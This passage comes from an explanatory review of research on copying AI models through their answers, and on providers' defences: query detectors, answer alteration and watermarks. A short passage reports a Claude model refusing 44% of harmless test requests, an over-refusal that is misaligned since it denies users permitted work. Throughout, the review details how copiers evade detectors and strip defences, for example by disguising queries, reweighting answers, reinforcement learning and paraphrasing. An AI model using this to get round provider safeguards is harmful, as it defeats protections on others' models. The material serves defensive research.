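|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 | 61.10 | 60.54 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
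| SODA | 60.86 | 61.12 | 61.44 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 | 61.05 | 56.30 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 | 59.10 | 57.69 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Only SODA's accuracy rose throughout, by about half a point in total. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how each obtains its prompts and what it trains on.

The choice of prompts explains part of the result. The shared pool was mostly chat messages, and only 2% of it came from the collection of school mathematics problems that also supplies GSM8K. A copier who sent 10,000 queries from this pool therefore received worked answers to about 200 such problems. Most of the extra queries dealt with things the accuracy tests don't measure. QEDKS generated all its prompts from a few seed questions, so additional prompts may have added little new information.

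The quality of the copy also depends on what the student trains on. Model Leeching trains its student on bare answers, without the teacher's working. With 1,000 queries, the student already had the lowest score in mathematics. With 10,000, its average accuracy fell by almost five points, and its answers resembled the teacher's no more than unrelated texts do.

Neither explanation accounts for the results of plain imitation. Its accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, but its fidelity fell by more than half, even though the prompts used to measure fidelity came from the same mixture as the training prompts. Over the same range, repetition rose from 12% to 46%, which suggests that the student was starting to get stuck in loops. Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at everything else, could be a cause, but this student saw each answer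 only once and so had little opportunity to memorise. Overfitting is more plausible for Model Leeching and QEDKS, which went through their answers twice. Liu and colleagues don't name overfitting as a cause. Comparing the loss on the training answers with the loss on teacher answers kept out of training would help to settle the question.

The difference between 100 queries and 10,000 could still matter to a provider, because Liu and colleagues used one fixed recipe for each method and didn't adjust it to the number of queries. A company with money at stake would notice the loops, change the settings and try again. It could also aim all its prompts at one valuable skill, send millions of them, and train the student further after copying. The experiment also used a small student and a teacher whose weights anyone can download, and a frontier model has skills that neither had.

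The tests differ greatly from the work that makes frontier models valuable. In five of the six, the student chooses between given options. The researchers scored these by checking which option the student assigned the highest probability, so it didn't have to write anything. A model that works as an agent might spend hours repairing a program, running it, reading the errors and changing its plan. A student could gain much of that ability, or none of it, with little change in its multiple-choice scores.

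### What the copier starts with

Image classifiers take little computation to train, so researchers can vary one condition at a time. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 copying set-ups against each of three classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. The copier sent between 1,000 and 45,000 queries and received only the chosen category for each, without probabilities.

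The student's starting point made a large difference. With 1,000 queries to the best teacher, a student that started from random weights reached 48.08% accuracy, while one already trained on a large public image collection reached 82.56%. The untrained student needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to match that. The two students also differed in design, so prior training may not account for the whole gap. Prior training can even make a student more accurate than its teacher. One pretrained student copied a classifier that was 91.76% accurate and reached 96.29%, which it could not have done by copying the teacher alone.

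The pictures mattered at least as much. This table shows the accuracy of the student with prior training when it copied the best teacher, whose own accuracy was 97.14%:

| Pictures sent | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training pictures | 82.56 | 88.73 | 92.07 | 93.87 | 95.39 |
| Similar public pictures | 73.20 | 83.81 | 86.13 | 89.01 | 91.44 |
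| Pictures from an image generator | 66.83 | 71.97 | 70.46 | 69.01 | 73.81 |

With real pictures, the student improved with every increase in the number of queries, though the gain per query kept shrinking. With generated pictures, it got worse between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and even at 45,000 it did worse than with 1,000 of the teacher's own pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that the generated pictures were too simple. Selecting them more carefully added about five points at 10,000 queries, but the student still did far worse than with real pictures. This makes the flat results for language models less surprising, since extra queries help only if they contain something the student still needs to learn.

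A copier with poor data may not notice that the copy is poor. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested the last student in the bottom row on other generated pictures, it scored 97.74%, so its copier would have thought it was almost as good as the original. On real photographs it scored 73.81%. A copier using the similar public pictures would have underestimated its student, which scored 77.50% on pictures from the copier's own collection and 91.44% on the real test.

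The students also learned their teachers' correct answers much better than the wrong ones, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise a copy of its model by its mistakes. In one of the experiments most favourable to the copier, the student had the teacher's design, its training pictures and 45,000 of its answers. It matched 98.44% of the teacher's correct answers but only 21.13% of its wrong ones. The teacher had misjudged 639 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the student gave the same wrong answer on 135 of them. Any accurate classifier would agree with the teacher on most of the other pictures, so the provider would have to build its case on those 135, and some of them probably confuse most classifiers in the same way.

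## Experiments with screening queries and altering answers

A finished copy is hard to recognise by its mistakes, which gives a provider good reason to screen queries or alter answers while the copier is still collecting them. Both approaches can hurt honest customers, so a useful experiment measures the harm to them as well as to the copier.

### Spotting a copier by its queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built an early detector based on how copiers of image classifiers made their pictures. Many copiers had few real pictures and produced more by altering them. In one attack, the copier takes each picture it has sent and makes every pixel lighter or darker by a tenth of the brightness range, in whichever direction most increases its student model's error. If the pictures are 28 pixels square, each altered picture is at a distance of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the picture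 it was made from. The collection doubles with each round, so many queries soon lie at nearly the same distance from an earlier one.

Ordinary customers don't follow such a recipe. PRADA measures the distances between a customer's successive queries, on the assumption that an honest customer's distances form a normal distribution, or bell curve. It checks them with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score close to 1 when the distances fit the curve and a lower score when they don't. If the score falls too low, PRADA raises an alarm. Juuti and colleagues reported that it detected all the earlier extraction attacks, with no false alarms.

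Those attacks suited the method. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA assumes a copier's queries come from clearly different sources, as they do when the copier mixes real pictures with synthetic ones. A copier that sends only photographs from a public collection, as in *Knockoff Nets*, need not create that mixture. PRADA also does badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran it on text queries, and it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, which is no better than chance.

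### Comparing windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong proposed a different detector, which judges a whole window of traffic at once. A single copying query usually looks innocent, but a thousand of them may cover a different mix of subjects from a thousand ordinary queries. The detector first converts each query into a list of numbers, using a model that places queries with similar meanings close together. It then compares the new window with a window of past ordinary traffic by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

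$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Here X and Y are the two windows, with m and n queries, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for very different ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each window and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.3. Two ordinary windows then give 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A copier who keeps asking about one subject might send queries with an average similarity of 0.6 to each other but only 0.25 to ordinary queries. Comparing the copier's window with an ordinary one then gives 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4.

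The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of ordinary windows and picking the value that 95% of the results stay below, so it needs no examples of copying. The false alarm rate in the experiments was far below the 5% this rule suggests, probably because the detector averages a new window's score over 20 comparisons, which evens out chance variation, while the threshold comes from single comparisons.

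The researchers tested 14 pairings of copying queries with ordinary ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. They also adapted older detectors to the same task. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic, and SEAT detects pairs of unusually similar queries. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, in percent.

| Detector | No copying (false alarms) | 5% of window is copying | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
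|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

MMD's false-alarm rate is low, but copiers are rare, so most of the customers it flags could still be honest. Suppose a provider checks one window from each of 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are copying. Even if MMD catches all 100, it will also flag about 300 honest customers, so three in four alarms will be false. That may be good enough for deciding which accounts to investigate, but not for banning them automatically.

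Copying is also easier to detect in larger windows. On five of the pairings, when copying made up 5% of the traffic, MMD flagged 1.2% of windows of 100 queries but 74.4% of windows of 1,500. A copier that needs only a thousand queries may never fill a large window by itself. The provider can pool several customers' traffic, but it then has to work out whose queries triggered the detection.

Copiers can also try to make their queries look ordinary. When Liu, Guo and Dong had a copier choose queries that kept the MMD score low, detection fell from 84% to 70% with copying at 5% of the traffic. The disguise also lowered the student's accuracy, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Once copying made up 10% of the traffic, the detector still flagged every window. The researchers tried only two such disguises, on one simple task, and acknowledge that a stronger copier might do better.

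A provider's record of ordinary traffic may also contain copying that it never noticed. When copying queries made up 1% of that record, the detection rate for copying at 5% of traffic dropped from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of honest windows, because clean traffic now looked unusual. This could be a serious problem for a popular service, which has no easy way to verify that its past traffic was clean.

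### Queries that look like everyone else's

In most of these tests, the copying queries and the ordinary ones came from clearly different sources. For example, one copier used sentences derived from Wikipedia, while the customers might submit film reviews. A detector can pass such a test by telling the two collections of text apart. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, who include two of the MMD detector's inventors, also tested a harder case. Its SeqKD copier drew on the pool of mostly real chat messages, while its QEDKS copier generated its own prompts.

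| Detector | Caught, natural prompts (SeqKD) | Caught, generated prompts (QEDKS) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated queries and almost no batches of natural queries. Each copier sent 20 batches of 50 queries, so 5% means one batch. The false-alarm rates are much less certain because they come from only four ordinary batches, and PRADA's 25% is one wrongly flagged batch. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary batch in five would still have a 41% chance of flagging none of the four. The batches were also smaller than the 1,500-query windows of the earlier experiment, which probably made the natural queries harder to catch.

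Larger windows can help only if copiers' queries differ from those of honest customers. If both follow exactly the same distribution, no test of the query text can flag copiers more often than it flags honest customers. The provider would then have to rely on other information, such as payment details or the timing of requests.

Copiers usually want a particular skill, and this disguise makes them send many queries unrelated to it. In the benchmark's pool, 6% of the prompts came from two collections of mathematics problems, so a copier who wanted those problems but kept to the pool's mixture would have to send about 17 queries for each one. Query detection may therefore do more to stop someone copying a narrow skill than to stop someone copying general chat.

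### Making suspicious customers do extra work

A provider could make its answers take more computation to obtain instead of blocking suspicious customers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes withholding each answer until the customer's computer has solved a puzzle. In a typical puzzle, the computer must find a number that produces a certain pattern when it goes through a scrambling function. Finding the number takes many guesses, but checking it is easy, and making the pattern one binary digit longer doubles the average number of guesses.

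The provider uses a technique from privacy research to estimate how much information each account's queries have extracted, and it gives harder puzzles to accounts that have extracted more than expected. It doesn't alter the answers, so an honest customer it wrongly suspects loses only time.

The extra work burdens the copier immediately, without the need for later evidence or a court. But the provider still has to tell unusual accounts from ordinary ones. A copier whose queries look ordinary would get easy puzzles, and so might one that spreads its queries over many accounts. The proposal also predates today's chatbots, and it's unclear how well its estimate of leaked information would work for long, open-ended answers.

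### Answers that teach less

If a provider can't tell who is copying, it can alter the answers it gives to everyone. Earlier defences for classifiers altered the probabilities but left the most likely label unchanged. *D-ADD* notes that a copier can defeat this by keeping only the most likely label. A chatbot's customers and copiers both receive text, so its provider has to alter the wording.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this one token at a time. They want the teacher to prefer tokens that are reasonable in context but would make a student worse if it trained on them. Testing this directly would mean training a student on every candidate token and measuring the result, for tens of thousands of candidates at each step. Their method gets a good approximation much more cheaply:

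1. The provider chooses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and some problems that test the skill it wants to protect. It calculates g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights θ would increase its errors on those problems fastest.
2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance in that direction, to θ + εg. The second copy is slightly worse at the skill.
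3. Before the teacher writes each token, both proxies assign a probability to every candidate. The provider scores each candidate x by how much more likely the worse proxy finds it:

$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta+\epsilon g)-\log p(x;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

4. The teacher picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)+\lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

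where τ is the usual setting for randomness and λ is the strength of the defence.

The shortcut works because the tokens that a slightly worse model prefers are approximately the ones that make a model worse when it trains on them. If a student takes a small training step towards a token, its errors change at a rate given by the inner product of the gradient of the errors and the gradient of the token's log-probability. The same inner product gives the rate at which the token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse.

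Suppose the teacher would continue a solution with "multiply" 60% of the time and "perhaps" 40% of the time, and that their scores are −1 and +1. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the provider multiplies the first probability by e^−0.5 and the second by e^0.5, then rescales them to sum to 1. "Perhaps" now appears 64% of the time. A token to which the teacher gives a very low probability would remain rare unless its score was very high, which is meant to keep the answers sensible.

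The teacher had 7 billion weights, and the proxy and the student had 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different families, Qwen and Llama, so the defence, antidistillation sampling, wasn't tuned to the student it was tested against. The researchers compared it with making the teacher's word choice more random. Extra randomness left the student worse than it had been before copying only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did this while the teacher was still 70% accurate.

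### Blending in a weaker model, or rewriting the answer

Running two proxies for every token is slow. Allouah and colleagues derived a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, from the game described earlier. They assume that an answer teaches the most when the teacher finds it much more likely than a weak student would. The provider therefore runs one proxy student alongside the teacher and chooses each token with probability proportional to

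$$p_{\text{teacher}}(x)^{1-\gamma}\;p_{\text{proxy}}(x)^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets how much influence the proxy has. If the teacher gives a clever step 80% and a clumsy one 20%, while the proxy gives them 20% and 80%, then γ = 0.65 reduces the share of the clever step from 80% to about 40%. A token that either model considers very unlikely tends to remain unlikely, so the text should stay fairly readable.

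*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that testing only the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because customers may also want to follow the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade how easily a reader could check each step, and Product-of-Experts received more high grades than antidistillation sampling. A human rater graded 30 of the answers without knowing which teacher had written them, and agreed with Claude fairly well.

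Another approach is to let the teacher finish its answer and then rewrite it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the best results came from rewriting the reasoning extensively. Swapping 30 tokens per answer had little effect, while another version changed over 100 on average. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, students trained on rewritten answers fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. However, a copier would notice such a collapse and could go back to the model it started with.

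Liu and colleagues found a far smaller effect in their benchmark, which tested antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and a third defence, DOGe. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer so that students learn less from its answers. The table shows the students' average accuracy, in percent, after 1,000 queries.

| Copying method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
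|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points and made the student's answers much less like the teacher's. The other changes, including slight improvements for two of the students on altered answers, are all about one point or less and could easily be noise.

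The test format may explain part of the contrast with the MMLU-Pro result. In most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, the student didn't have to write anything, whereas students in the trace-rewriting experiments wrote out their reasoning before answering. A student that has learned to reason badly could still do well when it doesn't have to write out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tested each defence at only one strength, so a stronger setting might have had more effect, though it would probably also have done more harm to customers.

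### Hiding the reasoning, and what customers lose

*DistillGuard* compares four simpler defences that a provider could apply after the teacher has written its answers: paraphrasing them, replacing some with deliberately wrong ones, cutting them off at a fixed length, or removing the reasoning and returning only the result. The paper tests nine versions of these defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 of other kinds. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained on the answers under each version.

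The table covers the strongest version of each defence and the milder length limit. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, HumanEval+ tests programming, and MT-Bench grades conversation from 1 to 10. The last column shows the average drop in the teacher's own scores on these tests under each defence, as a measure of what honest customers lose.

| Defence | Student, MATH-500 (%) | Student, HumanEval+ (%) | Student, MT-Bench | Average loss to customers |
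|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Mistakes in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. The programming scores barely changed, since the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems out of 164. One likely reason is that a working program contains the method, so the student can still learn a lot from it without the explanation.

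Some of the other defences hurt customers more than copiers. Putting deliberate mistakes in 30% of the answers cut the teacher's mathematics score by almost a quarter, while the student lost 1.2 of its 67.8 points. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming performance by about a tenth, apparently because the paraphraser broke some of the code, and it did not consistently protect against copying.

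Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the result, so the defence or the scoring may have lost correct answers when extracting them from the text. If the student trained on similarly damaged answers, they may explain part of its decline, and the experiment would then exaggerate the effect of hiding the reasoning. *DistillGuard* attributes the decline to the student learning to skip steps, and reports that the student ended up substantially worse at mathematics than before it was trained on any of the teacher's answers. A sensible copier would then leave out the mathematics answers and keep the programming ones.

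The experiment also used the simplest kind of copier, which doesn't filter the answers it collects. A copier that checked the mathematical results and ran the programs could throw out the deliberate mistakes. So the defences that failed here would probably fail against better copiers too.

### When the copier adapts

Allouah and colleagues tested one of the simplest ways a copier can adapt. As in the distillation game, their copier receives the same answers as an ordinary one but gives more weight in training to those that would help its student most. One altered answer began by discussing a spaceship's speed and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over. The adaptive copier would largely ignore this answer and learn mainly from those whose reasoning was still sound.

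The researchers used the same three models as Savani and colleagues. The table shows the accuracy of the teacher and the two kinds of student on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Test | Defence | Teacher (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93× |
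| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.00× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.33× |

Against antidistillation sampling, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by about 50% on both tests, from 34% to 52% on one of them. Against Product-of-Experts, the gains were 26% and 44%. Filtering out bad answers also helped, but less.

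Both defences look like poor trade-offs on GSM8K when the student adapts. Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of both the teacher and the adaptive student by about five points, so honest customers lost about as much accuracy as the copier, and generating the answers took almost three times as long. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about six points and the student's by about seven. On MATH, the teacher lost less accuracy than the student, but the differences were only two or three points and the results varied more between runs.

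A real copier could do more than reweight the answers. Libon and colleagues also used antidistillation sampling to show that whether a defence is judged effective can depend on how many queries a copier can make and which API features it can use. A defence that passes one test may therefore fail against a copier with a larger budget.

After copying, copiers can also train the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that serious copiers would do this anyway, because distillation followed by reinforcement learning generally beat either one alone in their experiments.

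Copying and reinforcement learning complement each other. Suppose copying leaves a student able to solve a hard problem in only 5% of attempts. That looks like failure, but the student has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Reinforcement learning can find those successes and make them more common. A defence that leaves the student unreliable but occasionally right may therefore look effective straight after copying, then lose its effect after reinforcement learning.

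Javaheri and colleagues tested this with antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The student was a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Copying the altered answers made it worse at first. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers, and did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, and its answers were too bad for any provider to sell. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

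They also found that a student can learn about as much from the reasoning summaries that commercial services return as from the full reasoning, if reinforcement learning follows. Their students were small, with at most 3 billion weights, and all the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to skills that a program can't check, such as writing a persuasive essay, so a defence might work better there.

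### Confusing only the suspects

A provider could avoid harming most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose giving those accounts mostly correct answers in a confusing style. An answer might use heavy jargon, read like rough notes, digress about an irrelevant problem, or begin with a wrong approach and then correct it. The style varies between requests so that the copier can't easily learn to recognise and remove it.

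The method adjusts the teacher's internal activity and doesn't need a proxy. The provider first collects plain and styled answers to the same questions, records the activity in a chosen layer while the model processes each, and averages the difference to obtain a direction v. When a suspect sends a query, it replaces the layer's activity x with

$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where α sets the strength of the style. Scaling the change to the size of x, written ‖x‖, keeps the effect steady over a long answer. The extra computation is small, so this is much cheaper than antidistillation sampling.

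With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, a mixture of the four styles lowered most students' accuracy on mathematics tests by about 6% to 12% of its usual level. The digressions alone cut one student's GSM8K accuracy by 32%. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice tests.

The defence still worked after the answers were paraphrased by DIPPER, a model built for that purpose, because changing words and reordering sentences left the digressions and wrong turns in place. It failed when the answers were rewritten by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a stronger model that anyone can download, and student models could easily learn from them again. Some styles even became better teaching material than before, apparently because the longer answers gave the rewriter more detail to keep. The claim that the method resists paraphrasing is therefore true only for fairly weak paraphrasers, and a company that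 can afford to train a competitive model could also pay for a better paraphraser.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also assume that the provider can already reliably identify copiers. When they altered half or less of the answers in the training set, the student did about as well as if they had altered none, and it did markedly worse only when they altered 75%. The provider would therefore have to flag most of a copier's queries. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the best detectors flagged every batch of generated queries but at most one in 20 batches of natural ones, so a copier using natural prompts would receive normal answers to almost all of them.

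## How a watermark passes into a copy, and what the test shows

A provider that can't identify copiers by their queries can still watermark every answer it sends, then look for traces of the watermark in later models. This works only if a student model trained on those answers picks up the watermark. Many watermarks for AI models don't carry over this way, because their inventors wanted to protect the file that holds the weights.

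### Marks in the model and marks in its answers

An owner can hide a watermark in the weights themselves. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from detecting watermarks in models trained on watermarked text. Different sets of weights can give identical answers, so an owner can encode a secret number by choosing between them. Anyone who steals the file also gets the number, but it doesn't pass to a copy made only from the model's answers, because those are the same whichever weights the owner chose.

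An owner can also train the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret trigger phrase. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a mark appears only when someone sends the trigger. Suppose the phrase "violet harbour 19" makes the model write about turnips. A copier who never sends that phrase collects no examples of this response for the student model to learn from.

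Researchers tried to close this gap for classifiers first. In DAWN (2019), Szyller and colleagues had the service secretly return wrong labels for about one in 200 queries and record them. A student trained on those labels tends to memorise them, and the provider can check for them later. In 2020, Jia and colleagues proposed entangled watermarks. They trained the teacher to use the same internal features for trigger inputs as for ordinary ones, so a student that learned the ordinary task would tend to learn the teacher's responses to the triggers too.

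GINSEW (2023) brought the idea to text generation by adding a secret wave-like pattern to the model's word probabilities. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) says that GINSEW's test assumes the provider has samples from the student's training data. The test's threshold also comes from trial and error, so the provider can't calculate how often it would flag a model that isn't a copy.

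### The green-list watermark

Most experiments on inherited watermarks use a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* to identify machine-written text. The provider keeps a secret key and repeats three steps for every token:

1. A hash function scrambles the key and the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, into a number. The same inputs always give the same number, but someone without the key can't predict it.
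2. The number sets off a random draw that puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. With γ = 0.25 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 8,000 are green.
3. The provider adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. Suppose the model is describing a cold day and would write "grey" or "overcast" with equal probability. If only "grey" is green, its probability rises to 88%. After a different preceding word, "overcast" might be green instead, so a reader sees no overall preference for either word.

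The mark is much weaker where the model has little choice of words. If the model gives "Obama" a 99% chance of following "Barack" and "Obama" is red, it will still write "Obama" at least 93% of the time. Computer code and mathematical results often leave little choice of wording, so they carry less of the mark than an essay does. This is a problem for providers because copiers also want these skills, but the explanations around the code or mathematics can still carry the mark.

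The test needs the text and the key but not the model. The provider recreates the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Text from a writer without the key should contain about γT green tokens. If the count is G, the provider calculates

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall. In a 36-token passage that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated, about nine tokens would be green by chance, but 28 were, which gives a z above 7 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a larger trial, a threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. In theory, that threshold flags unmarked text about three times in 100,000.

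### How a student learns a pattern without the key

A copier trains the student on the teacher's answers, without the key or the lists. In those answers, "grey" appears unusually often after certain words, and the training loss falls as the student reproduces this pattern. After enough examples, the student has learned some of the teacher's biases, phrase by phrase.

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues tested how completely a student model could learn a watermark. They generated 640,000 passages of 256 tokens with a watermarked Llama 2 7B (the teacher), trained an unmarked copy of the same model (the student) on them, and looked for the mark in 200-token passages by the student. With δ = 2 and a hash of one preceding token, the median p-value was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the teacher's passages and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the student's. With δ = 1, the medians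 were 10⁻⁵ for the teacher and 0.02 for the student. Unmarked text gives a median of 0.5. More training strengthened the student's mark, with no sign of levelling off.

Gu and colleagues set out to teach a model the watermark, and they used more than 160 million tokens of watermarked text. A real copier would probably use less and mix it with other data, which would leave a fainter trace. If a student model writes 28% green tokens where 25% is expected, nobody could notice the difference in a single answer, but the provider can ask more questions and combine the results.

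| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 280 | 2.2 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,800 | 6.9 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

About one in 70 student models not trained on the watermarked answers would show a surplus this large by chance at 1,000 tokens, and about two in a trillion would at 10,000. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the chance variation grows with its square root, so ten times as many tokens make z about three times as large. A fainter mark takes far more text to detect. If 26% of the student's tokens were green instead of 28%, the provider would need 90,000 tokens to reach the same z of 6.9.

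### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

The green list makes some words more likely overall than they would be without the watermark, which can lower the quality of the text. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, avoids this by changing only how the model makes its random choices. As Dathathri and colleagues describe it, the provider hashes the key with the last few tokens, four in their experiments, to give every candidate token a string of secret scores, each 0 or 1. The model then draws several candidates from its ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score wins each pairing, and ties are settled at random. The second round uses the second score, and so on until one token remains.

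Suppose a tournament has one round and two candidates, and the model would write "grey" or "overcast" with equal probability. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its probability is 25%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. These cases balance out, so "grey" still appears half the time across many contexts. To detect the mark, the provider recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

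Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. In a live trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, they compared marked with unmarked answers and found no loss of quality. Google later used the watermark in Gemini. They designed it to identify text, which is easier than finding the mark in a student model. The four-token hash probably makes the mark harder for a student to inherit, since longer windows left weaker traces in other schemes.

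Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says this was to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and mentions that other major developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic. So the marks exist because of transparency rules, whether or not they also help against copying. They cover the API as well as the chat apps. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 watermarked models, but warns that on six of the older ones the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes settings such as the randomness of the word choice.

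Claude's watermark carries no information about the customer, so if Anthropic found it in a student model, the watermark alone couldn't show which account had collected the answers. Anthropic also calls a detected watermark "not fully conclusive" even for ordinary text, because Claude may only have translated or proofread someone else's work.

Outsiders without the key have trouble checking whether a service uses a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 by asking it to finish a sentence with one of four listed words. A watermark should shift the choice in a way that depends on the tokens just before it. The first ten attempts found no such shift. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when the preceding words have already appeared. Claude was copying those words from the prompt, so if Anthropic's version also counts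 words in the prompt as having appeared, the chosen word would have been unmarked.

Desyatirikov then had the model write a 40-digit number before choosing a fruit. On Fable, the share of answers with the favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two still-unmarked Claude models. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others. This broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned test was inconclusive. The share also varied by 59 points on an open model with no watermark. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic marked one of the two comparison models, Sonnet 5. Its variation rose from 12 to 47 points and followed nearly the same pattern of digits as Fable's. The other, Haiku 4.5, showed no clear change after Anthropic listed it as marked.

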